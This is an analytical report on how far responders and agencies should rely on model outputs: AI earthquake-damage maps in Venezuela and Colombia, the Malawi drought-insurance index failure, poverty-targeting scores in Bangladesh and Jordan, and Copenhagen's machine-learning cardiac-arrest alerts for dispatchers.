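Agencies passed the estimate on with even less explanation. The World Bank set the official figure of 856 beside "other early assessments" in the thousands. Its footnote for those assessments cites a single *Guardian* article, whose web address refers to more than 58,000 buildings "estimated to have been destroyed". The Pacific Disaster Center, which supplies disaster data to governments and aid agencies, stated as fact on 7 July that the earthquakes had damaged or destroyed tens of thousands of buildings, with no source beside the claim. A reader of both documents might think that two institutions had confirmed the radar estimate, but the World Bank's wording appears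 to come from that same estimate.

A coordinator who took 58,870 as a count would be over-relying on that figure, and one who discarded the radar map because the government had found only 855 damaged buildings would be under-relying on the map. None of this shows that a rescue team went to the wrong place because of a headline.

### How HOT combined three AI sources and asked volunteers to check them

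HOT had up to three AI sources for each area. Its own model graded the damage to each building, while Microsoft's AI for Good Lab and the radar analysis by Scher and Van Den Hoek marked buildings only as damaged or not. HOT combined them using H3, a grid that divides the Earth's surface into hexagons, here about 50 metres across. HOT placed more confidence in a hexagon when more sources flagged it. It calls its grades for individual buildings advisory and treats the neighbourhood as the more reliable unit, which makes sense because one misread building matters less there.

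Agreement is weaker evidence when the sources share a weakness, and both HOT's model and Microsoft's used photographs taken from above. Microsoft's analysis also didn't cover Caracas or Naiguatá, so a hexagon there might have had less agreement only because there were fewer sources.

Even with a single model, the choice of what to display can change which place seems to need help first. These are the results of HOT's own model as of 2 July:

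| Area | Buildings assessed | Flagged with any damage | Graded as destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caracas | 157,252 | 13,827 (8.8%) | 246 (0.2%) |
| La Guaira | 18,430 | 3,244 (17.6%) | 140 (0.8%) |
| Catia La Mar | 24,495 | 3,063 (12.5%) | 285 (1.2%) |
| Caraballeda | 5,366 | 434 (8.1%) | 59 (1.1%) |
| Naiguatá | 2,438 | 519 (21.3%) | 16 (0.7%) |
| Morón | 12,369 | 982 (7.9%) | 75 (0.6%) |

Caracas would rank first on a map coloured by the number of flagged buildings, Naiguatá on one coloured by the share of flagged buildings, and Catia La Mar on one that showed only destroyed buildings. Caraballeda looks mildly damaged if minor damage counts, because its flagged share is smaller than that of Caracas. But Copernicus named it as one of the most seriously damaged places, and its share of destroyed buildings fits that description much better. A search team looking for people under rubble needs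 the figures for destroyed buildings in the last column, though even those don't show how many people were inside.

The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team (HOT) then put the flagged hexagons on MapSwipe, an app in which volunteers inspect satellite images. *Role of GeoAI in Damage Assessment for Disaster Response* reports that 600 volunteers took part over four days. The app asked them whether an area had suffered any damage, and they could answer "yes" or "uncertain". HOT left the radar results out of this check because a change in a radar signal is hard to confirm in a photograph. The checked map therefore excludes anything that only the radar detected, which may include real damage.

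Under the voting rule in Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team's *Validated damage areas*, HOT accepts a hexagon as confirmed damage if more than half of the volunteers mark it as damaged. Otherwise it stays "uncertain", even if nobody voted for damage, because the rule has no "undamaged" verdict. In the data, a volunteer who saw intact roofs is in the same category as one who couldn't tell. This is cautious, since a photograph from above can't prove that a building is sound, but it means the volunteers can never mark an area as undamaged. HOT publishes the share of votes for damage, so users can distinguish six votes out of ten from ten out of ten.

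The volunteers saw only areas that at least one optical model had flagged, so they could catch false alarms but not errors of omission, where both models had missed a collapsed building. They also worked from overhead photographs, which hid soft-story damage from them as well as from the models. The International Charter Space and Major Disasters, through which space agencies share satellite data, lists a product called "AI generated, Human validated building damages" on its page *Earthquake in Venezuela*. Readers could easily take "human validated" to mean that an engineer had inspected the buildings in person.

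The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team reports that a decision is easy when many volunteers agree and hard when their votes conflict, and that several people can be wrong together. It concludes that organizations should publish such maps only with caveats, and that remote checking doesn't give the full picture until someone combines it with field data. A majority rule can settle conflicting votes, but a second image or a visit may help most where the vote on a map hexagon is close, such as six to four.

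HOT released the first version of its map on 28 June, four days after the earthquakes. The Pacific Disaster Center describes the first 72 hours as the race to reach survivors. By that measure the map came too late for the most urgent searches, but it could still help direct inspections, shelter and aid.

### Colombia: 2.1 million buildings in under five hours

Radar can be much faster. After a magnitude 7.4 earthquake in Colombia in August 2026, the UN's World Food Programme (WFP) ran an automated system that compares Sentinel-1 radar images taken before and after a disaster. WFP's *Augmented Building Damage Assessment* (2026) reports that the system assessed 2.1 million buildings across 150,000 square kilometres in under five hours, for less than 20 dollars; an analyst checking one building a minute, day and night, would need four years.

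Sentinel-1 images are much less detailed than the photographs HOT used, but sharp photographs are often unavailable. *The Potential of Copernicus Satellites for Disaster Response* (Dietrich, Alfredsson and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents 10,315 pairs of before-and-after images, assembled to test whether coarser satellite images can support building damage assessment.

WFP gives no validation result for Colombia. In the city of Pereira, the system flagged 8,918 of 81,266 buildings. WFP describes the system as detecting "possible" damage, but writes in its caption for Pereira that the buildings "were damaged". The count alone doesn't show how many really were. Suppose the system catches 80% of damaged buildings. If 10% of Pereira's buildings were damaged, about 6,500 of the 8,918 flags would be correct, a positive predictive value of 73%. If only 2% were damaged, about 1,300 would be correct,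 or 15%.

A map like this can still be very useful for deciding where to look next. A team that sends a drone over an undamaged suburb because of the map loses about an hour. But if a coordinator uses the map to decide which town gets no team, a mistake could lead to deaths, so she would need to know how many damaged buildings the system misses. WFP says the analysis helped teams prioritize assessments and target resources, but it doesn't describe a decision that changed.

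### How often the labels disagree

Even people who label damage carefully can disagree when they look at different images. In *Now you see it, Now you don't*, Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) compared damage labels from drone and satellite images of 15,814 buildings, taken after Hurricanes Harvey, Michael and Ian. People assigned all the labels on the same scale, and reviewers checked them in two stages. The drone and satellite labels still differed for 29.02% of the buildings.

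The 29% is the most favourable figure, because many buildings had several satellite views and the researchers picked one that matched the drone label whenever there was one. When they used the satellite view closest in time to the drone's, the labels differed for 32% of buildings. Two satellite views of the same building differed only 7.4% of the time, so sloppy labelling can't account for most of the gap.

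The satellite labels were usually milder than the drone labels. Of the buildings with minor damage in the drone images, more were labeled "no damage" than "minor damage" from the satellite images. The gap was wider for major damage, where more than twice as many buildings received a lower grade as received the same one. But the total number of destroyed buildings was about the same from both. That is encouraging for search teams, who mainly look for collapsed buildings, but it may not hold for earthquakes. All three disasters were hurricanes, and an earthquake can collapse a building while leaving its roof looking intact.

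Nobody knows which labels were right, because the researchers had no inspections from the ground. Drone images show details as small as 2 to 5 centimetres, while satellite images show details of 30 to 80 centimetres, so the drone labels are probably closer to the truth, but flood damage may not show in either. The same problem affects the models. HOT trained its damage model on xBD, a collection of satellite images that people had labelled for damage by eye, so a model could match every label and still miss damage that the images don't show.

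Damage labels are rarely compared with real inspections, and Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues found only two comparisons that tested automated labels. In the larger one, with 830 buildings, the model's average precision, which measures how well it ranks damaged buildings above undamaged ones, was 0.81 or 0.86 out of 1, depending on how the researchers converted the inspectors' grades into "damaged" and "undamaged". So models can do well by this measure, at least where someone has checked.

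After the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey, Voelker and colleagues compared satellite damage maps with each other and with surveys on the ground. They found that the maps disagreed and researchers would need far more ground data to establish how accurate each method was. Some disagreement was inevitable because the maps measured different things. Copernicus analysts graded buildings or whole city blocks by eye, Microsoft's model calculated what percentage of each building looked damaged, and the radar maps showed how much each pixel had changed. The Turkish government published damage grades from its own inspections of about 1.3 million buildings, but revised them over the following month, presumably in part because residents had objected.

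### Drones, speed and what responders asked about

Drones solve some of the problems of satellites but produce more images than people can look at. At recent disasters, drone teams delivered between 47 and 369 gigabytes a day, often by physically carrying the data out. After Hurricanes Debby and Helene in Florida, Manzini, Perali and Murphy used their model on drone images to assess 415 buildings in about 18 minutes. They expected such systems to speed up decisions by at least a day, because decision-makers otherwise tend to see the images the day after the flight.

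On disasters that were not in its training data, the model had a macro F1 score of 0.554, against 0.175 for random guessing. An F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms for one grade of damage, and the macro F1 score is the average across all grades. A perfect score is 1. In Florida, people inspected every result before passing it to emergency managers.

Manzini, Perali and Murphy also trained 91 disaster practitioners from 57 agencies to use the system, and were surprised by how little the practitioners cared about its accuracy. They asked only one question about how the model had performed in tests. They mostly wanted to know whether the results would fit into their existing work and match the maps they already used. Of the 21 who answered a survey afterwards, nine expected to use the system in the 2025 hurricane season, eleven said maybe and one said no.

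The practitioners had a point, since accuracy alone doesn't show whether decisions improve. But an agency that never asks about errors won't find out that satellite labels tend to understate damage, or that a badly aligned outline can make a damage grade wrong. The researchers had not yet measured how the system affected decisions, so the extra day is expected but unconfirmed.

### Documented harm and plausible risk

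No published study appears to have shown that a damage map changed a rescue decision. The Pacific Disaster Center says that it provided building damage data for planning searches in Venezuela and that rapid analysis "helped save lives", but it doesn't identify a team that went somewhere else because of a map. UN-SPIDER, the UN programme for satellite information in disasters, says that satellite data helped aid organizations prioritize. Euronews' *How NASA, Microsoft and the EU use AI* (2026) calls AI a key ally for emergency crews. These claims may all be true, but none of the three sources reports what a coordinator would have decided without the map.

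Uses of damage maps outside rescue are easier to find. Voelker and colleagues used satellite maps to help choose where engineers should survey buildings in Turkey. UNDP says its rapid satellite analysis in Venezuela helped set priorities among municipalities and guided the deployment of engineering teams. UNDP's debris estimates also show why a first estimate needs checking. On 29 June it estimated 1.2 million tonnes and warned that field inspections had to validate the figure. By mid-July, after sharper images and field checks, the estimate had risen to 2.1 million tonnes.

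The clearest documented harm involved human labellers. After Hurricane Laura, agencies in Lake Charles, Louisiana, used drone images instead of inspecting buildings on the ground. People mislabelled the damage, and repairable houses were demolished, according to a 2024 National Academies study cited by Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues. The agencies then rejected virtual inspections for future disasters. They may have moved from over-relying on the images to under-relying on them, since remote inspection could still help them decide which houses to visit first.

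People could plausibly mistake an unmapped area for an undamaged one, but there seems to be no documented case of a search team skipping a district for that reason. A blank patch on a damage map can mean that cloud covered the ground, no satellite took a picture, the model detected no damage, or the damage isn't visible from above. HOT could assess only places with images from both before and after the earthquakes, and UN-SPIDER warned that earlier images were scarce for parts of the affected area. The nearest evidence is about crisis forecasts rather than damage maps. Utkar, who writes for the AI company Omdena, reports that forecasts based on incomplete data sometimes rated regions as less at risk than conditions on the ground suggested, and that in several instances the regions with the weakest data were the most vulnerable. Analysts responded by marking regions with weak data for closer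 review.

Such an error could also persist after the first map. In early July, UNDP and the Venezuelan government flew drones over the priority areas that the first satellite analysis had identified. That was a sensible use of a few drones, but they would probably have missed any district that the analysis had missed. Sending a few flights to places that the first map left blank would be one way to find such districts. HOT publishes the boundaries of the areas it assessed. If the final map includes them, users can distinguish areas that nobody assessed from areas where the model detected no damage.

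To learn whether damage maps improve rescues, researchers would need a coordinator's plans from before and after she saw the map, and records of what teams found in the districts they searched first and in some they searched later. Some of these records may already exist, because the Pacific Disaster Center tracked the locations and assigned sectors of all 67 international teams in Venezuela.

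## Models that decide who receives food and cash

Governments and aid agencies that hand out food and cash often have less freedom to overrule a model than a search coordinator has to disregard a damage map, because they have agreed in advance to do what the model indicates. They rely mainly on poverty scores and triggers. A poverty score ranks households by how poor they probably are, and the programme pays the poorest first until its money runs out. A trigger releases money for a whole country or district when a forecast or an index crosses an agreed threshold. Errors in a poverty score may affect only some households, but a trigger that fails can leave out everyone in the area.

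A government that adopts a binding trigger commits to following the model's advice in every case, before anyone has seen that advice. It gives up its power to override the result, usually deliberately.

### The Malawi drought of 2015–16

Malawi bought drought insurance for the 2015–16 growing season from African Risk Capacity (ARC), an insurer linked to the African Union. The policy was parametric, meaning the payout depended on a modelled index rather than measured losses. ARC calculated the index with Africa RiskView, a conventional risk model rather than an AI system, with rules and settings chosen by people.

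*The wrong model for resilience* (Reeves, 2017), a report for the charity ActionAid UK that argues against such insurance, explains how the model worked. The model estimated rainfall from satellite data and compared it, for each ten-day period, with the water that maize needs at that stage of growth. Where the crop had gone short, the model used fixed data on how vulnerable local people were to estimate how many the drought had affected, then converted that number into the cost of helping them. Malawi paid a premium of $4.7 million and would receive a payout if the model estimated that more than 1.39 million people were affected and that helping them would cost more than $58.58 million. By Reeves's calculation, ARC would then pay about 27% of the cost above $58.58 million, up to a maximum payout of $30 million.

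In April 2016 Malawi's president declared a state of emergency. In May a national committee working with UN agencies estimated that 6.5 million people would need food aid, a figure that later rose to 6.7 million. The Africa RiskView model estimated that the drought had affected 20,594 people. At the model's figure of $42 a person, helping them would cost less than $0.9 million, far below the threshold. The model also placed all 20,594 in two central districts, although the committee's field studies had found that the south was worst affected.

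Malawi had planned to receive any payout in May and start distributing food by August, but the government and ARC argued for months. A senior official told Reeves that ARC's secretariat refused to review the decision and that the government had to take its case to ARC's board. In September a newspaper reported that the two sides had agreed on $4 million. ARC told Reeves that they had only agreed to correct the crop named in the policy and had not negotiated, but it confirmed that it had no set process for reviewing payout decisions.

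African Risk Capacity (2016) published its explanation on 14 November. It had first checked Malawi's customised model and found that it performed as expected and that the satellite rainfall data matched measurements on the ground. Together with researchers from a university in Lilongwe, it then surveyed households. The model assumed maize that takes 120 to 140 days to grow, but many farmers had switched to a variety that takes 90. The season's rain was particularly bad for the faster maize. A fast-growing plant has little time to recover with later rain if a dry spell comes when it most needs water.

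Correcting the crop in the model raised its estimate of the number of people affected from 20,594 to about 2 million. ARC issued an amended policy and announced a payout of about $8.1 million, which Malawi received in January 2017, eight months later than planned. The payout covered about 2% of the $395 million that the government had estimated the whole response would cost.

ARC says that the corrected model gave a reasonable picture of the situation, but its estimate of 2 million people is still far below the committee's 6.7 million. Much of the gap comes from what each figure counts. The committee counted everyone who would lack food. The model left out people who were hungry because of the previous year's drought and floods, or because maize prices had risen by more than 60%. The index was a proxy for one season's drought damage, but a government that wanted to feed hungry people needed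 an estimate of everyone who would lack food.

The index didn't rank the years well either. ARC calculated that the policy would have paid $15.6 million for the previous season, when the committee counted 2.8 million people short of food. Malawi would have received about twice as much in a year with less than half as many hungry people. One likely reason is that the model compared each season's rain with the median of the previous five, so a dry season that followed several dry years looked normal.

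The crop assumption was probably not the only error. In an interim analysis that Reeves cites, ARC found that switching the model to the faster-maturing maize raised the estimated number of people affected, but not by enough to trigger a payout. ARC also described the case as a "perfect storm" in which several inaccuracies that usually cancel out all skewed the result in the same direction.

### What a stated error range would have shown

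ARC later asked the World Bank to examine how much the model's results depended on its settings. In *Risk Model Sensitivity & Robustness*, Bavandi (2017) changed the inputs one at a time and then in combination, and recorded how far the estimated cost moved from its default value. For maize in Malawi, the estimate stayed within $75 million of the default in nine years out of ten, and within $15 million in two years out of three. In years when the model showed a large loss, these ranges widened to $100 million and $50 million.

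If the government had seen one of these ranges in May 2016, beside an estimate of less than $1 million, ARC's choice of which range to print would have mattered a great deal. The payout threshold was about $58 million above the estimate. It was well outside the two-in-three range, which would have made the result look settled, but inside the nine-in-ten range, which would have shown that other defensible settings could lead to a payout.

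Even the wider range would have been a weak warning, because it would have appeared beside every low estimate, including those for years with good harvests. The ranges for large losses would not have applied, because Bavandi defined a large loss as one above $10 million in the model's own output, and the model, with the wrong crop in its settings, classified a disaster as a quiet year. Bavandi also measured only how much the output changes when the inputs change, not how close it comes to real losses, so "nine years out of ten" is not a calibrated 90% confidence level.

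The ranking of the inputs would have been more useful. In large-loss years, changing the length of the crop's growing cycle affected Malawi's result more than any other plausible change of setting. If ARC and the government had known this in 2015, they could have asked a sample of farmers what they were planting, instead of settling the dispute with a household survey after the harvest failed.

### Why better algorithms don't solve this

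ARC suggested that the error in Malawi may have come from fitting the model to past droughts instead of to current farming. Machine-learning models are also fitted to past data, and they fail in the same way when something missing from their data changes. The case is therefore relevant to them, although it doesn't show how well they predict droughts. A check for unusual inputs might not have helped in Malawi, because the rainfall data were accurate and the model had no data on what farmers had planted that year.

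In the World Bank's *Poverty monitoring in crisis*, Yoshida, Kawashima and Takamatsu tested how well models estimate poverty during crises. Full surveys of household spending are rare in poor countries, so statisticians estimate poverty between surveys from traits such as housing, education and household size. The researchers tried four methods, from simple linear regression to deep learning. In Uganda, poverty rose from 18.5% to 21.9% after the Covid-19 lockdowns, but the models predicted a fall. In Afghanistan, it rose from 38.3% to 54.5% over five years of crisis, but the models predicted between 34% and 43%.

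The choice of algorithm made little difference, because a family's roof and schooling stay the same when it loses its income. When the researchers added indicators that change quickly, such as whether the household had eaten meat or sugar in the past week, linear regression gave national rates of 21.2% for Uganda and 53.3% for Afghanistan. These rates don't show that the same indicators would identify the right households. Families would also have a reason to hide that they had eaten meat if it affected their benefits.

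### Scoring households by predicted poverty

The usual poverty score is called a proxy means test. Researchers survey a few thousand households in detail to measure how much each person consumes. They fit a formula that predicts consumption from traits that are easier to check, such as the number of rooms, the roofing material and the number of children. The agency collects only those traits from everyone else and uses the formula to rank households by predicted consumption.

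The traits explain less than half of the variation in most places. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) tested such formulas on households in nine African countries. The share of variation that linear regression explained ranged from 12% in Ethiopia to 50% in Burkina Faso. XGBoost, a popular machine-learning method, explained slightly more in four countries and slightly less in five, and it ranked households slightly less well in all nine.

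When Covid-19 arrived, Togo's government wanted to send emergency cash by mobile phone through a programme called Novissi, but it had no poverty data for choosing recipients. *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022) describes how the government first used satellite images to find the poorest districts. Surveys then measured the wealth of some phone subscribers, and a machine-learning model learned which patterns of phone use went with poverty. The government used the model to pick the poorest subscribers in those districts. Emily Aiken and colleagues evaluated the programme and found that this method reached the poorest people better than selecting recipients by place or occupation.

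Those alternatives were crude, so the result doesn't show how phone data compares with a household survey. In Afghanistan, phone data was slightly less accurate than survey data at identifying ultra-poor households. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review, reports the chance that each method ranks a random ultra-poor household as poorer than a random household that isn't ultra-poor. That chance was 0.68 for phone data, 0.71 for measured consumption, 0.73 for a list of assets and 0.78 for phone and survey data together, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

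The gap was much larger in Bangladesh. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods of choosing recipients for a programme that gave about $300 each to 22,000 households. The programme could pay 21% of households and aimed for the poorest 21%, so a perfect method would have found all of them.

| Method of selection | Share of the poorest 21% it found |
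|---|---|
| Proxy means test from a household survey | 52% |
| Phone data and machine learning | 32% |
| Selection by a community meeting | 26% |
| Selection by area | 24% |
| Lottery | 21% |

Even the best method missed nearly half of the poorest households, and phone targeting identified only 11 more in every hundred than a lottery would have. Phone targeting came close to a survey that asked people to rate their neighbours privately, but it did not match the proxy means test. The charity GiveDirectly, which ran the programme with the researchers and the government, nevertheless says that phone targeting "matched survey-based methods".

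The best argument for using phone data is its low price. Visiting every household uses up money that could have gone to the poor, and this matters more when an agency must screen many households for each one it pays. Aiken and colleagues estimate that phone targeting, despite its errors, would do the most good in up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes.

### How scores age

A household's score can go out of date if its circumstances change after the survey, such as when the father loses his job. The scoring formula can also go out of date, for example if owning a phone no longer indicates that a family is better off. *Moving targets* (Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock, 2023) used surveys from six countries to study when agencies need to update such models.

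Fresh data doesn't fully solve the problem. *Shooting a Moving Target* points out that proxy means tests predict the lasting part of a household's income, so an updated score may still miss a sudden loss. In *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (2026), which covers four countries, phone data also predicted lasting poverty better than temporary hardship, even though phone records change daily. The study had only one round of surveys in each country, so it could not test whether phone data picks up a change in a family's fortunes. That is a serious gap for emergency aid, which often goes to people who have just become poor.

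Local knowledge also becomes outdated, but perhaps more slowly. *A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* (2022) describes research in Burkina Faso in which both proxy means tests and community rankings became less accurate over time. The communities had partly anticipated who would be poor later because they gave weight to traits that predicted future poverty.

The same paper criticises agencies for discarding old data whenever they refit a score. It proposes updating the formula's weights, θ, by Bayes' rule, with all the data z collected up to the latest round:

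P(θ | z₁, …, zₜ₊₁) ∝ P(z₁, …, zₜ₊₁ | θ) P(θ).

The plausible weights are those that fit both the prior expectations and all the evidence so far. Using all the evidence wastes less information, but it treats old and new data as equally relevant, which the paper calls questionable. After farmers switch crops or a war begins, an agency that counts each of ten old surveys as much as one new survey will adapt too slowly.

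### Jordan's Takaful and its critics

Takaful, a Jordanian cash programme that the World Bank helped to finance, pays selected families between 40 and 136 dinars ($56 to $192) a month. The National Aid Fund, the government agency that runs it, first removes applicants who don't meet basic conditions. A formula with 57 indicators then ranks the rest, using records from 37 government agencies and the families' own answers. In the first half of 2022, more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places. The programme would have had to reject at least 280,000 of them however accurate the formula was, though some would have been ineligible anyway.

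Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) objects to several indicators. Families rank as less poor if they use more electricity, although poor families often live in badly insulated flats with old appliances. An old car also counts against them, even if they need it to fetch water. Applicants said they had to understate their expenses because the online form rejected anyone who spent more than they earned. The formula counts only Jordanian citizens, so a Jordanian woman with a foreign husband and three children counts as a household of one.

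The fund replied that no single indicator excludes a family, except owning a car less than five years old or a business worth at least 3,000 dinars. It said about a quarter of recipients own cars. It allows expenses up to about 20% above income, and says it set this limit because many applicants had declared high expenses and no income. The World Bank called Takaful one of Jordan's most redistributive and cost-effective anti-poverty programmes. According to the government, a World Bank simulation with survey data found that the formula approximates poverty well.

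Both sides could be right about electricity. A weight can improve the ranking on average and still be badly wrong for a family in a cold flat. Human Rights Watch's 70 interviews show that such cases occur but not how often. The fund could have settled much of the dispute by publishing its error rates, but it declined to release even the full list of indicators, saying they were for internal use and constantly changing.

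The complaint about foreign husbands would remain even if predictions were more accurate, because the formula correctly applies a policy of leaving out non-citizens. The largest disagreement, which is about money, would also remain. Human Rights Watch wants Jordan to replace the ranking with benefits for all children, old people and people with disabilities. It cites an estimate that a modest version would cost less than 1% of GDP in its first year. The World Bank considers ranking by poverty one of the most cost-effective options for governments with tight budgets.

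### Home visits, appeals and community checks

Fund staff visit applicants' homes, in person or by video, and correct the record if, for example, a family that reported living in a tent lives in an apartment. The formula then ranks the family again. Staff have less power than they would with an override, because they can correct the facts but can't change the formula's weights. This treats families consistently, but it can't help a family whose electricity bill is accurate but misleading. Staff's own ideas about poverty can also influence the process. One couple said the interviewer on a video visit asked them to point the camera at "something messy".

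No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how often aid workers override a poverty score, or whether the people they add are poorer than the people they remove. There is also little evidence on appeals. The National Aid Fund received about 100,000 appeals between January and October 2022, which it attributed to tighter eligibility rules. It had 107 employees for the whole programme, or about 930 appeals per employee. The fund reported a response rate of 98%, but a response may not resolve the appeal. One widow whose children are not Jordanian citizens appealed online, and the fund confirmed its decision without giving a reason.

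The number of appeals is a poor guide to the number of errors. Many people appeal because they are poor and disappointed, even if 120,000 others are poorer. Others never appeal because they don't know they can. In a 2020 survey of applicants, 75% were unaware that they had a right to complain about the registration process. People who receive money by mistake don't appeal either. To learn from appeals, an agency would have to record how many succeed and why, and visit a random sample of rejected families who did not appeal.

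The Bangladesh study tested community meetings, which are a more direct check. In each neighbourhood, 12 to 25 residents together picked the poorest fifth of households. They found only 26% of the households with the lowest consumption, but the organisers had asked them for those with the lowest "socio-economic status", a broader concept. The residents were more likely than the formula to choose widows and widowers, perhaps because they knew about troubles that a survey misses, or because they thought widows deserved help whatever they consumed.

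A different idea of need explains only part of the result. When Aiken and colleagues compared the methods with households' own views of how poor they were, the meetings still did no better than phone data and worse than the proxy means test. Neighbours' private ratings did best. An agency that wants local knowledge may therefore do better to ask people individually than to call a meeting.

### Binding triggers or human review

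The first argument for binding triggers is speed. Food aid does the most good before families have sold their animals and gone into debt, and ordinary fundraising is slow. In July 2016 Malawi was still $304 million short of what it needed for its response. A fixed rule should also protect payouts from political pressure. If payouts are open to negotiation, a government with powerful friends or a loud press can get more than a hungrier neighbour, and an insurer can look for reasons to pay less. ARC had passed more than half of its drought risk to commercial reinsurers, who based their price on the agreed conditions. Germany, one of ARC's main funders, insisted that the Malawi case must not become a precedent for negotiating after a trigger had failed.

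Malawi's experience supports human review because the problem could have been noticed at the time. The committee's estimate of 6.5 million people came out in May, the month when the payout was due. A person with the authority to compare it with the model's figure would have known at once that something was wrong, though not what the error was.

The binding rule also sped up aid less than its supporters hoped. Reeves reports that two of the three payouts ARC had made before Malawi's missed the target of reaching people within 120 days. The contract did not provide for a review, so the one that took place had no deadline and no agreed grounds. This produced both the delay and the suspicion of bargaining that a binding rule is supposed to prevent.

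One compromise is to add a second trigger based on field observation. Suppose a model misses 30% of severe droughts and gives a false alarm in 5% of other years, while a field assessment misses 20% and gives a false alarm in 10%. Suppose also that their errors are independent.

| Rule for paying | Severe droughts missed | Other years with a payout |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 30% | 5% |
| Either signal is enough | 6% | 14.5% |
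| Both signals required | 44% | 0.5% |

A policy that paid on either signal would have helped Malawi, but one that required both would not have. Paying on either signal nearly triples the needless payouts in this example, though, and the insurer would charge for them. The threshold also needs care because Malawi's committee counts hunger from every cause. It found 2.8 million people in need in the previous year, so a threshold at the policy's figure of 1.39 million would have released money two years running. The government helps to produce the committee's estimate and would also receive the payout, so an insurer would want an independent team to survey a random sample of villages. Paying part of the sum on the field signal alone, and the rest after a review with a fixed deadline, would limit the cost of a false alarm.

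Reeves suggests another option, a separate fund for cases in which the model has clearly missed a crisis. The insurance contract would stay binding and the reinsurers would owe nothing extra, but donors would have to pay for the fund. ARC had no such fund because it didn't expect these misses to matter at the national scale.

A programme like Takaful could make a similar compromise by reserving, say, 12,000 of its 120,000 places for people who win an appeal or are nominated by neighbours. Those places would otherwise go to families near the formula's cut-off, where the ranking is least reliable at distinguishing one household from the next. The reserve would improve the programme if reviewers chose poorer families than the ones they displaced, which the agency could check by surveying some families from each group.

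## Emergency calls and ambulance dispatch

A dispatcher who misjudges an emergency call may have only a minute or two to correct the mistake, whereas a family wrongly rejected by a poverty score can appeal. The evidence is better for dispatch than for damage maps or aid targeting, because researchers have randomly given or withheld advice during real work. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, reviewed 18 studies published since January 2021 and found two such trials. The trial in Copenhagen found no clear benefit from alerts about cardiac arrest, while the one in Sweden found a modest benefit from a ranking of waiting patients.

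### Copenhagen's cardiac arrest alerts

In a cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping, and the patient dies unless someone quickly starts chest compressions (CPR). The dispatcher has to recognize the arrest from what a bystander says and then talk the bystander through CPR. Each minute without resuscitation lowers the chance of survival by about 10%, according to *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021), an assessment of the Copenhagen system that two of the trial's researchers helped write. Each of Copenhagen's roughly 65 dispatchers gets only 10 to 20 cardiac arrest calls a year, so they have little practice.

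The software transcribed each call and calculated the probability of cardiac arrest every second from the words so far. If the probability passed a threshold, an alert appeared on the dispatcher's screen. The developers made the software ignore background noise because it had misclassified passing buses and scraping chairs as the gasps of a dying patient.

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial that ran from September 2018 to December 2019, so the technology is now old. When the software flagged a call as a suspected cardiac arrest, the trial randomized whether the dispatcher saw the alert. Dispatchers recognized 296 of 318 confirmed arrests with the alert (93.1%) and 304 of 336 without it (90.5%), a difference that could well be due to chance (p = 0.15). They took about 1.7 minutes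 to recognize an arrest with or without the alert.

Dispatchers without alerts recognized 90.5% of the arrests counted in the trial, but dispatchers recognized only 77.5% of the 1,110 arrests among all 169,049 calls the software processed. The software flagged 85.0% of those 1,110. The trial rate was higher because the trial counted a call only if the software had flagged it and a national registry later confirmed the arrest. This excluded every arrest the software had missed, and Zicari and colleagues report that people and software missed the same patients, though the software missed fewer.

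A rough calculation shows how far their misses overlapped. If dispatchers recognized 90.5% of the arrests that the software flagged, those alone make up 0.85 × 0.905, or 77%, of all arrests. That is nearly the whole of the dispatchers' 77.5%, so they can have recognized very few of the arrests that the software missed. (The calculation is rough because the trial also left out some flagged arrests, such as those where someone had started CPR before the call.)

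The trial therefore had little room to show a benefit. Blomberg and colleagues had planned it around a 10-point difference, the gap between software and dispatchers in an earlier study. But dispatchers without alerts recognized 90.5% of arrests, so even perfect compliance could have added only 9.5 points. The published counts give a 95% confidence interval that runs from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7. The trial was too small to distinguish an alert that did nothing from one that caught most of the arrests dispatchers would have missed.

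### Was it unreasonable to ignore the alerts?

Blomberg and colleagues attribute the result to dispatchers not complying with the alerts, and say that in hindsight they should have given dispatchers more training. In 22 calls, the dispatcher saw a correct alert and still did not recognize the arrest. Another 32 arrests went unrecognized in the group of calls where the alerts were hidden from dispatchers. If dispatchers had seen and heeded every alert, they would have recognized all 54 arrests.

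Obeying every alert would also have sent many crews out unnecessarily. Only 17.8% of the alerts were correct, compared with 55.8% of the dispatchers' own suspicions. Nearly two thirds of the 4,283 false alerts concerned patients who got a full cardiac arrest response anyway, so obeying those would have required no extra responses. Obeying the other 1,519 would have meant about 28 more full responses for each additional arrest found, and would have increased the number of ambulances sent with lights and sirens by 2.7%.

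The 17.8% overstates how useful the alerts are to a dispatcher because it includes calls where she already suspects an arrest, and alerts on those calls add no new information. On these figures, alerts that contradict her are right roughly 54 times in 1,573, or 3.4%.

By the rule given earlier, full compliance was worthwhile only if finding one arrest was worth more than 28 needless responses. At the 20 to 1 used in the earlier ambulance example, the dispatchers would have been right to refuse. Most people would probably value finding an arrest more highly than that, but recognizing an arrest does not always save the patient. Fewer than one patient in ten generally survives a cardiac arrest outside hospital. If recognition raised the chance of survival by five percentage points, finding the 54 extra arrests would save between two and three more patients, with around 560 extra responses for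 each. Whether that is worthwhile may depend on how many crews a city has to spare.

Zicari and colleagues report, however, that dispatchers were instructed to respond to an alert by asking again whether the patient was conscious and breathing. Asking takes seconds, so it is worth doing even if the alert is right only 3.4% of the time. A dispatcher who dismissed an alert without asking was under-relying on it, but one who asked, heard convincing answers and sent a lesser response was not, even if the patient did turn out to be in arrest. The published results don't show how many of the 22 missed arrests were of each kind, so the charge of non-compliance is hard to judge.

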